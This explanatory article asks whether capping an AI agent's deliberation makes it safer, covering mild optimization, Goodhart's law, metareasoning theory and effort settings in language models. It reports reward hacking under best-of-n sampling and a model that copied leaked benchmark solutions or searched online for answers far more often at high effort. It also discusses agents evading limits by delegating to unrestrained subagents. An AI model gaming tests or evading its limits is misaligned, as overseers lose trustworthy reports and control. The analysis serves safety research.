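# Does limiting how much an agent deliberates make it safer?

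## What it means to limit an agent's deliberation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Its deliberation is any computation it does before acting, such as predicting what an action would lead to, comparing alternatives or, if it is built on a language model, writing out a chain of reasoning. Some researchers have proposed limiting deliberation as a safety measure because designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. An agent that searches very hard for the best way to meet a slightly wrong objective may find one its designers would have rejected, which a less thorough search might miss.

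Game programmers have long done something similar. Taylor and colleagues (2016) note in a survey of open safety problems that programmers often limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent may search, because a strong chess program would otherwise easily beat any human player and the real aim (a good contest) is hard to specify. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, generalized the practice, proposing to restrict a machine's computing power and memory so that its abilities do not exceed human ones by several orders of magnitude. Developers now routinely cap how much computation their agents may use, though mostly to control cost and delay.

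### Search and the score it uses

Much deliberation is search, in which the agent generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and picks among them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as a variant of scoring each option in a space and choosing the one that scores highest. The score the agent uses is its proxy objective. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it.

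Best-of-n sampling is one of the simplest forms of search. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a language model produces n independent responses to the same prompt. A reward model, which is a second model that estimates how good a response is, scores each one, and the procedure returns the response with the highest score. The budget, or limit on deliberation, is n. Other agents have budgets in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), steps, seconds or dollars, but n is easier to reason about because raising it by one adds one more candidate and changes nothing else.

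Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so this works better than picking at random, but the chosen players will on average be less skilled than someone would expect if they took height as a direct estimate of skill. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish this mild failure from a worse one, in which hard optimisation reaches options so unusual that the measure is no longer related to the true objective. This problem may not be visible under weak optimisation.

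The budget matters even when the two models stay the same. Suppose that one response in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score despite being worthless. A single draw returns such a response 0.1% of the time. The best of 10 is worthless about 1% of the time, the best of 100 nearly 10%, and the best of 1,000 about 63%. A larger n also turns up better responses that don't exploit the flaw, so quality can improve for a while before it gets worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as a common trend in earlier experiments, and Khalaf and colleagues call the point where the true reward peaks the hacking threshold.

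This is the basic case for a limit that stops deliberation at the peak. However, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the peak requires true scores as well as proxy scores, and designers with plenty of true scores would have less need for a proxy.

### One pink car

*Mild optimization*, a reference entry on GreaterWrong, a discussion site for AI and rationality, illustrates the worry about open-ended optimisation with a standard example. An operator asks a very capable agent to paint one car pink, but an agent that maximises the number of pink cars would go on to fill galaxies with them.

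The obvious fix, bounding the goal so that the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, does not bound the agent's effort. An agent that maximises its expected score then maximises the probability that at least one car is pink, and that probability never quite reaches 1, since a camera might be faulty or a memory corrupted. The agent therefore ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above a plan with a 0.999 chance, however much more harm it does to the rest of the world. The AI Alignment Forum's reference entry *task goal* makes the same point with the enchanted broomstick of Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which has orders to fill a cauldron. Each further bucket makes it very slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

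The operator wanted "mild optimization", in which the agent paints the car and stops because it is not optimising that hard. Taylor and colleagues describe this as using plans that are clever enough without being "maximally clever", and they class it as an open problem. One obstacle is that there is no agreed measure of how hard a system is optimising, which makes it difficult to penalise a system for optimising too hard. They also observe that many AI systems are mild only because they lack the resources to optimise harder, a safeguard that weakens as the systems improve.

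Mild optimization is easy to confuse with low impact. A low-impact agent has few side effects, but it may put unlimited effort into minimizing them. Suppose designers penalise an agent for every difference between the world in which it acts and the world in which it does nothing, and then ask it to build a house. Living in the house would change the owner's life in many ways, all of which count as impact. Taylor and colleagues point out that the agent could get a better score by building the house and keeping the owner out of it. An agent that optimised mildly would be less likely to exploit this flaw in the penalty. But mild optimization doesn't guarantee low impact, because an easy, unambitious plan can still have enormous effects. GreaterWrong's entry therefore treats the two properties as complements.

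### Four kinds of limit

A hard cap ends deliberation at a fixed limit, even if the work is unfinished. In best-of-n sampling, the cap is n, the number of candidates generated. Caps work best with an anytime algorithm, which returns its best answer so far whenever it is interrupted. Best-of-n qualifies if it keeps track of the leading candidate as it goes. A chain of reasoning may not, because the answer often comes at the end. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes budget forcing, which cuts off a model's reasoning at a set length. The method can also lengthen the reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop.

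A penalty on computation lowers the agent's payoff for each unit of thinking, so the agent stops when the expected improvement no longer exceeds the penalty (the difference between the two is the value of computation). *e1* (2025), on training models to control their reasoning effort, illustrates the principle with a maths test, where a model that returns every answer after time is up is worth less than one that guesses. In best-of-n sampling, if proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of n draws is n/(n+1), and the nth draw adds 1/(n(n+1)). With a penalty of 0.01 per draw, the agent should stop after nine draws. If the task is worth a hundred times as much, the same penalty allows 99. A penalty therefore restrains an agent least when the stakes, as the proxy measures them, are highest, and its size does not reflect where the proxy fails.

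A third approach sets a threshold for "good enough" and lets the agent stop at the first option that passes it. Agents that accept any such option are called satisficers. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.9, best-of-n becomes "draw until one passes", which takes ten draws on average. The effect depends greatly on what the threshold applies to. The bounded goal for the pink car applied it to the outcome, and the agent kept raising the probability of success. The AI Alignment Forum entry applies it to the plan, so any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron to 90% is acceptable, and the agent gains nothing from more effort. But a plan that floods the workshop would also pass, and if no easy option reaches the threshold, the rule doesn't limit how long the agent searches.

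The remaining kind restricts how far ahead an agent plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that plans only N time steps ahead, although it goes on acting indefinitely. Such an agent never invests in new capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off, which makes it easier to oversee, and mistakes in the part of its objective that concerns the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. The paper adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness in a conflict with it. *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) treats the horizon used in training as a setting that trades safety against performance. It gives no guarantee against exploits longer than the horizon, because the agent may prepare for one by accident if the preparation happens to score well within the horizon, and then need only a few steps to finish. A short horizon also doesn't limit how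 many plans an agent compares, so it could still consider a million one-step plans.

### Three places a limit can sit

A limit can sit outside the agent, in the program that runs it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, lists a maximum number of turns (rounds of tool use) and a maximum spend in dollars. Neither is set by default. When an agent reaches either limit, the program ends the run and reports an error, without relying on the model to stop. Spending by subagents, which handle parts of a job for the main agent, counts toward the same dollar cap, so an agent can't exceed its budget by delegating.

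A limit can also be part of the agent's objective. The agent then weighs a penalty for thinking against the gain, or checks a plan against a threshold, and stops when its objective favours stopping. But the penalty is also a proxy. It may count tokens or seconds, while the designers care about how hard the agent is optimising, and an agent could lower the count by moving computation somewhere it isn't counted.

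Current language models often learn during training to limit their own deliberation. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each response by choosing one of three modes: almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning. The training reward favoured each mode at a different response length, and hard caps kept the modes distinct. Mean response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. *LAPO* (2025) presents a similar method, which aims to turn length control from an external constraint into an intrinsic ability. Commercial models work this way too. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation, Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much, and the developer's "effort" setting is only soft guidance. These learned limits depend on how well the model judges difficulty. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time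 Intelligence* warns that a model that judges difficulty poorly may stop too early on hard problems.

The same limit can be part of the objective during training and part of the model's habits afterward. For example, a penalty on long responses shapes those habits during training, but the finished model need not calculate any penalty when it answers a question. Other limits are set from outside but depend on the model to follow them. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a number of tokens and the model receives a running countdown, but the company calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap".

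### Thinking, goals and permitted actions

Limits on thinking differ from limits on goals, such as "one car" or "before 1pm". The pink car example shows that an agent can put unbounded effort into a bounded goal. Limits on thinking also differ from limits on permitted actions. Anthropic's agent software has a "plan" mode in which the model may explore and plan but may not edit source files without approval, which restricts its actions but not its thinking. Conversely, an agent with a cap of two turns and access to every tool has little room to deliberate but can still delete a directory in one of those turns. When the software refuses a tool call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, so blocking an action does not always end the search for a way to do the job.

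In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky summarizes the case for restricting the thinking itself as "don't run the search", rather than ensuring that the search returns the right answer. He names two obstacles. The first is that more cognitive power is useful for nearly any goal, so an agent has a standing reason to acquire it. The second is that a general reasoner has no separate module for each subject that designers could turn down independently.

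Many practical settings mix these categories. For example, a cap on turns limits rounds of tool use, so it restricts acting as well as thinking. If an agent does less damage under such a cap, the shorter deliberation may not be the reason.

Whether limiting deliberation makes an agent safer depends on whether the limit reduces harm while it holds, and whether it continues to hold. Best-of-n sampling suggests that a limit can reduce harm, at least where harmful options are rare and take a long search to find, but it may also cut off the thinking that would have revealed a danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) noted that most methods of this kind had not been tried in frontier models. The exception was the short-horizon training of Farquhar and colleagues. A limit may also not last, because further training could change the agent's habits, and an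 agent able to alter itself or build others could obey its own limit while handing the task to something without one. GreaterWrong's entry describes that possibility as the key unsolved part of mild optimization, since the easiest way for an agent to get a car painted might be to build an unrestrained maximiser to do it.

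## When it pays to stop thinking

Economists and AI researchers were studying when an agent would benefit from ending its deliberation decades before anyone proposed limiting deliberation as a safety measure. Thinking takes time, energy or money, and beyond some point the benefit of further thinking is too small to justify using them. Rational metareasoning, the field that studies this trade-off, has a precise rule for when to stop. But the rule maximises the agent's own utility as the agent estimates it, so an agent with a flawed objective can follow the rule perfectly and still do harm.

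### From satisficing to the value of computation

Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, credit Herbert Simon with coining the term satisficing in 1955 and say that most later theories leave open basic questions such as when someone should satisfice. One answer is that an agent should settle for a good enough option when finding a better one would take more effort than the improvement is worth. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the resources that computation uses, from Type II, which takes them into account. Horsch and Poole (1999), in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, give each policy two values, one that ignores the computation needed to find it and one that subtracts a penalty for that computation. The policy that is best when computation is ignored may be a poor choice once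 the penalty is subtracted.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for individual steps of thinking in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the value of computation (VOC) that amounts to:

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

Here c is a computation the agent could do next, b is its current beliefs, and b′ is its beliefs after doing c. V(b) is the expected utility of the action that looks best given b. The agent can't know in advance what it will conclude, so it averages over the possible results (the E in the formula). It then does the computation with the highest value, or stops thinking and acts if no computation has a positive value.

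A computation can improve a decision only if at least one possible result would change the agent's choice. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Site A holds gold worth 5 with probability 1/8, site B holds silver worth 3 with probability 1/2, and site C holds copper worth 2 with probability 1/2. Not digging is worth 1, because it saves the cost of digging. Without more information, the robot should dig for silver, for an expected payoff of 1.5. A perfectly reliable test for silver takes three units of time. Half the time, the test finds silver and the robot gets 3. Otherwise, the robot can switch to an option worth 1. Testing first therefore raises the expected payoff to 2.

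Suppose that each unit of time reduces the payoff by 0.1. Testing for silver is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, more than testing for gold or copper. If the test finds silver, the robot should dig at once. Testing for gold could still change the robot's decision, but it would add only about 0.06 to the expected payoff, less than the 0.2 deducted for the time it takes.

Conitzer and Sandholm cap thinking time instead of penalizing it. Their robot has five units of time for tests. After it finds silver, its best policy is still to run the gold test, because using the two remaining units carries no penalty. An agent under a cap will therefore keep thinking for tiny improvements until it reaches the cap, whereas an agent that is penalized for thinking stops once the improvements are smaller than the penalty.

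### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

Stopping early is easier with an anytime algorithm, which can always return its best answer so far. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988 (Horvitz and Klein, 1995, *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*). Eric Horvitz had been developing the same idea under the name "flexible computation". He measured the value of computation as the gain from acting later on a better result instead of now on the current one, minus the loss from the delay.

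Horvitz and his colleagues built Protos, a system that applied this measure to decisions in emergency and intensive-care medicine, where waiting can harm the patient. Protos gradually tightened the upper and lower bounds on a probability that the treatment decision depended on. It stopped and recommended an action when tightening them further was no longer worth the delay, even if the probability was still uncertain.

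Horvitz and Klein extended the approach to mathematical proof, where even an unfinished attempt can be useful. Their program tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by searching for a counterexample. The more it searches without finding one, the more likely it is that the conclusion follows. If p is the initial probability that the conclusion follows, and q is the probability that the search so far would miss a counterexample if one existed, the updated probability is p / (p + q(1 − p)). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the updated probability is about 91%. An agent facing an urgent decision could act on that without waiting for the proof.

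To plan how long to think, an agent needs a forecast of how its result will improve with time, which researchers call a performance profile. The agent could use this forecast to set a time limit before it starts. It could also monitor its progress and revise the limit, since some problems turn out to be easier than expected. Conitzer and Sandholm list Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein's 2001 work on monitoring anytime algorithms among the methods that base their forecasts on the results so far.

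### Reasoning as a decision process

An agent choosing what to think about next faces a series of decisions under uncertainty, which *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) models as a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions that change the state, and rewards. At the metalevel, the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations that change those beliefs. Each computation brings a small negative reward. One further action ends deliberation, and its reward is the payoff the agent expects from the best available action, given its current beliefs.

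Their running example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run slow, noisy simulations of the damage to each city, and has to choose which to run and when to stop.

The reward for stopping depends on the value the agent expects, which may differ from the value it gets. Callaway and colleagues note that the two are equal on average if the agent's model is unbiased. If the model overrates certain plans, the error counts as a benefit, so a computation that uncovers an overrated plan appears very valuable. The stopping rule doesn't correct for this, and an agent with a flawed objective will keep thinking as long as it expects to find plans that score well on that objective.

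Calculating the exact value of a computation means considering every computation that might follow it. As a shortcut, Russell and Wefald suggested evaluating each computation as if it were the last. This works when each step of thinking helps less than the one before, but otherwise the agent stops too soon.

One of Callaway and colleagues' test problems shows how this happens. An agent must predict whether a stock will go up or down, and its reward is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each step of deliberation produces one noisy hint. If the agent starts with no idea which way the hints will lean, the first one raises its expected reward from 0 to 1/3. The second can only confirm the first or cancel it out, so on average it adds nothing, and an agent following the one-step rule stops. But a second and third hint together would raise the expected reward to 0.4, which is worthwhile if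 each hint takes 0.01 off the reward. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of computation more accurately. It came within about 5% of the best possible performance for every deduction they tried, and beat the one-step rule by 20% on average where more than one hint was worthwhile.

In the tornado example, failing to evacuate a city in danger would do great harm. One simulation may not be enough to rule out the danger, but two or more might be. A manager who considers simulations one at a time could conclude that none is worth running, and evacuate a city that was never in danger. Horsch and Poole describe similar plateaus in their algorithm, where no single observation improves the plan but two together would. A limit on deliberation that stops an agent on such a plateau saves very little computation compared with the loss in plan quality.

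### The ticket machine

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) uses a simple gambling problem to connect the theory to AI safety. (An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, so its objective can refer to that process.) A machine prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and charges a fee c for each. The player may buy as many as they like but can cash in only the highest. Each ticket represents a plan, its number represents how well the plan scores, and the fee represents the effort of coming up with the plan and evaluating it.

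Suppose the player's best ticket so far is u. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − u, and if it does, the average improvement is (1 − u)/2. The expected gain from another ticket is (1 − u)²/2. Buying another ticket stops being worthwhile when this gain falls below c, which happens when u exceeds 1 − √(2c).

With a fee of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five is worth more than that, so the player buys five on average. If the fee is above 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying. The player maximises expected winnings after fees, but behaves like a satisficer by taking the first ticket above a threshold. Kinniment stresses that the agent is still a maximiser, and settles for a good plan only because it expects to lose more than it gains by searching further.

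If the prizes are 100 times larger and the fee stays at 0.02, the fee is a hundred times smaller relative to the prize, so the threshold rises to 0.98 of the maximum. Only one ticket in fifty exceeds this threshold, so the player buys 50 on average. In general, the average length of the search grows with the square root of the stakes.

Now suppose the objective is flawed because one ticket in a thousand is a misprint, which shows the highest number but is worthless, like the flawed responses in the best-of-n example. The player cashes in a misprint about 0.5% of the time at the original stakes and about 5% of the time at the higher stakes, where each mistake costs a hundred times as much. The fee gives the player some protection, since a player who could search for free would eventually turn up a misprint, but like the penalty on best-of-n sampling, it protects least when the stakes are highest.

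The example also shows the benefit of monitoring. With a fee of 0.01, a player who must choose the number of tickets in advance should buy nine, as in best-of-n sampling with the same penalty, and makes 0.81 on average after fees. A player who looks at each ticket before buying another makes about 0.86 and buys seven on average.

The same reasoning works for other distributions. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) considers a searcher facing closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and range of possible prizes. Each box has a "reservation price", which is the best prize so far at which opening the box would only just be worthwhile. Weitzman showed that the searcher should open the boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop when the best prize so far is higher than the reservation price of every box still closed. Raising the fee for a box lowers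 its reservation price. The rule requires the boxes' contents to be independent, and Weitzman warns that it does not extend easily to other cases.

An optimal searcher of this kind prefers long shots. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. The first saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, costs more to research, and takes twice as long. Taken alone, the first is worth almost three times as much, but the company should start with the second because a big success would end the search. A bad result does little harm because the company can still turn to the first. This order makes sense if the company can measure the savings accurately. If the measurements are sometimes badly wrong, starting with the options most likely to give extreme results may also mean finding the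 extreme errors sooner.

Some results support modest thresholds even for a selfish agent. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) analyses an agent that tries one strategy after another until it finds one good enough to keep. The best threshold is always finite and above the average reward. Setting the threshold too high reduces the agent's reward more than setting it too low, so an agent that is unsure what rewards are available should lean towards a lower one. But this caution also fades when the agent has longer to search, because the best threshold rises.

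### Reasoning about reasoning

Calculating the value of each computation itself takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) explains that choosing computations optimally is harder than choosing actions optimally, which Lin and colleagues had proved for a general class of problems. Reasoning about how to metareason more efficiently only moves the problem up a level. Sezener argues that an agent that already reasons well would probably be worse off with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would use more computation to reach the same answer.

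A moderate amount of deliberation can be better than either extreme. Sezener compares this to training a neural network. Changing the network's weights at random takes little computation but works badly, while Newton's method calculates the best local step but needs a lot of computation to do it. Stochastic gradient descent takes many approximate steps that each need little computation, and it often does best. Metareasoning systems make similar compromises. Some apply the one-step rule, some work out their stopping rules in advance, and others, like Callaway and colleagues' program, learn them from experience.

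Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the difficulty remains even when an agent can predict exactly how much its thinking will help. In their example, a newspaper company must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It can use an anytime algorithm to improve the routes in any city, and it knows how much each hour of computation will save. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should instead spend them all on the third city, which saves 4. They proved that dividing up the time is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The division becomes easy if each extra hour always helps less than the last. However, many algorithms have a set-up phase that produces no improvement, and some begin improving again after a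 change of method.

Deciding what to think about is harder when an agent doesn't know what thinking will reveal. Choosing which action to evaluate next is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even if each evaluation takes a single step and every action turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. Choosing which tests to run to work out the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder.

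Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate this last problem with a robot that stops at a gap in the floor, which could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other test could settle the question alone. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land.

For both the robot and the newspaper company, a larger budget changes what to do first as well as how long to continue. An agent that knows its budget may therefore behave quite differently when the budget grows, so tests under a small budget could be a poor guide to its behavior under a large one. Conitzer and Sandholm recommend looking for fast approximations, and even suggest "meta-metareasoning" to control the metareasoning, so they don't regard their results as an argument against it. In practice, any agent facing such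 problems has to use a rule of thumb to decide when to stop, so where it stops depends on how its designers built or trained it.

### How current models get their limits

Many language models now have effort settings like the one for Anthropic's Claude. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, point out that similar names conceal quite different mechanisms, and list how several developers built theirs:

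| Model | How it gets its limit |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | The program that runs the model interrupts its reasoning when it has used up its thinking budget. |
| gpt-oss | Training taught the model to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The developers trained specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then trained one model to imitate them. |
| Kimi K3 | Training penalised attempts that went over a token budget for each problem, and counted what the model wrote when calling tools. |
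| Inkling | Reinforcement learning gave the model a numerical effort value and charged a cost for each token. |

Of these, only Qwen3's interruption limits thinking regardless of what the model has learned. The others shape the model's habits during training. Kimi K3's penalty resembles the digging robot's cap, because it applies only when the model exceeds its token budget. Inkling's per-token penalty is closer to the value of computation, because more thinking is worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to outweigh the penalty.

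De Sabbata and colleagues based a training method directly on the formula. For each question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. Each chain's reward was its benefit, measured as the increase in the log-probability the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. They discarded the chains that scored below the average for that question, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process five times. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way answered 63.5% of test questions correctly, using an average of 146 tokens of reasoning. The same model trained only on chains that led to correct answers, with no length penalty, scored 61.9% with 215 tokens. The reduction in tokens was largest on easy questions, so the model had learned to adjust its reasoning to the problem rather than shorten it uniformly.

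The benefit term requires a known correct answer, which is available for school mathematics and science quizzes. For open-ended tasks, developers would have to use a proxy for the correct answer, and training would then reward reasoning that improves the proxy score. The stopping habits the model learns may also not suit tasks unlike those it trained on.

Sun and colleagues measured how effort settings affect eight models. To separate the cost of extra effort from its benefits, they looked at tasks that a model had solved at every setting. On these tasks, higher settings cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, which suggests that the models didn't stop when further thinking had no value. On software repair tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high effort. They conclude that effort works more like a multiplier on computation than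 a cap.

Turning reasoning off did not always save computation either. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

Higher effort also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to look up answers. The original version of the software repair benchmark accidentally left the official solutions in the project history, and a copied fix counted as a success. The model looked up the solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to find answers online on 9% of tasks at low effort and 68% at extra-high effort.

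The models were also poor at judging in advance how much thinking a task would need. When Sun and colleagues asked them to choose an effort level from the task description, the models' choices were no better overall than random ones. A simple form of monitoring, which starts at the lowest effort and switches to the highest only if an external check finds the answer wrong, worked much better. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut costs by 17% compared with always using the highest effort. This method requires a reliable way to check answers, which many real tasks lack.

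### An agent that manages its own budget

In September 2026, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave metareasoning a much larger role in *Thinking Before Thinking*. They built an agent in which one part, the controller, only decides what to work on next, and other parts, the workers, do the work. In each cycle, the controller assesses what the workers have produced, proposes several next steps, evaluates which is worth doing with the remaining budget, and sends instructions to the workers. It can also stop and submit an answer. A language model judges which step is worth doing, without calculating the value of computation, and the controller's own calls to the model count toward the budget.

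Dahal and colleagues compared the meta-reasoning agent with a simpler agent that had the same workers and budget but chose each action in a single step, based on the full history of the run. One test, ProgramBench, requires an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Each agent could make up to 1,200 calls to a model and stop at any time. With GPT-5.5, the simpler agent used about 18% of its allowance and scored 63.7%, while the meta-reasoning agent scored 71.5%. Across the three models tested, the meta-reasoning agent used between 89% and 101% of its allowance. It could go slightly over because the software enforced the limit only between cycles and let workers that were already running finish.

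The larger budget helped mainly because of how the controller used it. When the budget grew from 400 to 1,200 calls, the meta-reasoning agent's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 64.1% to 71.5%, while the simpler agent's stayed near 64%. At small budgets the extra control could lower the score, as Sezener's argument would suggest. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the meta-reasoning agent scored 56.6% and the simpler agent 62.7%. The meta-reasoning agent also did worse on chess problems, apparently because it sometimes reconsidered correct answers. The two agents differ in several ways, including how they store their progress, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the gaps in their scores. Calls also vary in length, so the same number of calls can involve different amounts of computation.

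The agent that reasoned about the value of its own thinking thought more than the simpler agent, which may seem surprising. The theory predicts this when calls carry no penalty up to a cap. Any call that might improve the answer is then worth making, unless the agent has a better use for it, and a better controller finds more such calls. Stopping early had limited the simpler agent's deliberation, though nobody had set that limit, and improving the controller removed it.

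## What can be proved about stopping short with a flawed objective

An agent can use the value of computation to estimate when further thinking stops being worthwhile. Its designers care about when further optimisation stops improving results under the true objective, which is a different point. Several proofs show that stopping early can help, but each depends on an assumption about how the proxy differs from the true objective, and under some assumptions stopping early only makes results worse.

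### Overrating the winner

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with options that are all worth exactly 0. Each option's estimate has a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with 10, about 2.51 with 100, and about 3.24 with 1,000. The option with the highest estimate is still worth 0, so someone who trusts that estimate will be disappointed by the full amount.

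Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that, in general, the estimate for the option with the highest estimate is on average too high or, at best, exactly right. This winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. The estimate for the best option is right on average, so the winning estimate averages at least that option's true value. The winning option can't be worth more than the best one, so its estimate can't be too low on average.

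The effect is largest when the options are equally good, and shrinks as they move apart. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a gap of 1 between neighbours, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Shared errors also matter less than independent ones. If a reward model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking and the choice stay the same.

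More search can make an agent overrate its chosen option more without making that option worse. If every option is worth 0, the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth the same as the first. Suppose instead that true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. On average, half of a high score is then true value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 10 options scores 2.18 on average and is worth 1.09, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29. Stopping at 10 instead of 1,000 therefore roughly halves the overestimate, but it also roughly halves the true value of the chosen option.

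The agent could correct for the error by halving every score. This is a simple case of a Bayes estimate, which combines each score with what the agent already knows about typical values. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an estimate removes the predictable disappointment but does not necessarily lead to a better choice. Halving every score leaves the same option on top. But it would shorten the search of an agent that weighs expected improvement against the effort of further thinking, because the expected improvement from each further candidate would be half what it is under the raw scores.

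### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Demski and Garrabrant describe four forms of Goodhart's law, using a classification by David Manheim and Garrabrant. The optimizer's curse is the mildest of the four, and they call it regressional Goodhart. The basketball team chosen by height is an example.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches unusual options for which the correlation no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, an intelligent agent manipulates the proxy. This can happen without an outside adversary, because a search through a large enough space of programs or plans may find some that are themselves designed to exploit the scoring.

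Demski and Garrabrant suggest that these forms tend to appear in a set order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If so, a limit on search could prevent the last two, which are more dangerous, even if it left the first two in place. Tests under a small budget could also miss the last two, which is another reason for designers not to rely on such tests.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

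Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation of why a proxy can help at first and do harm later. They study Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where a policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

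The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but often with many more dimensions. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. Expected reward therefore rises at a steady rate in one direction, like height on an evenly sloping field.

The proxy reward and the true reward each have such a direction, and the angle between the two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. The calculation leaves out any part of a reward that no policy can affect. At an angle of 0°, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. At any angle below 90°, moving a policy from the interior of the polytope in the proxy's direction also increases its true reward.

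The trouble with pursuing a flawed objective starts at the boundary of the available options. For example, a walker in a fenced field should go as far north-west as possible but has instructions to go north. The two directions are 45° apart, so every 100 metres north brings the walker 71 metres further north-west. Then the walker reaches a fence and has to follow it to get any further north. If the fence runs 30° east of north, another 100 metres gains 87 metres to the north and 26 metres to the north-west. If it runs 60° east of north, the same distance gains 50 metres to the north but loses 26 metres to the north-west.

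An optimiser that always takes the steepest route up the proxy turns each time it meets a boundary. Karwowski and colleagues proved that its proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. Later parts of the route therefore tend to run at a wider angle to the proxy's direction and are more likely to lead away from the true objective. True reward need not fall, because moving along the boundaries may still increase it, and a fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is small.

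### A rule for when to stop

Suppose designers don't know the true reward but know that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. An optimiser is about to move from policy A to policy B, which has a higher proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues proved that B could be worse than A by the true reward exactly when

(proxy reward of B − proxy reward of A) / (distance from A to B) < sin(θ) × (size of the proxy reward)

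The size of the proxy reward is how much it rises per unit of distance in its own direction. For the walker this is 1 metre per metre, so with θ at 45° the right-hand side is 0.71. Along the first fence, the walker gains 0.87 metres of northward progress per metre, so it is safe to follow. Along the second, the gain would be only 0.5, so the walker should stop on reaching it. If the gain per unit of distance falls along the path, as it does on the steepest route, stopping at the first step that fails this test gives the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

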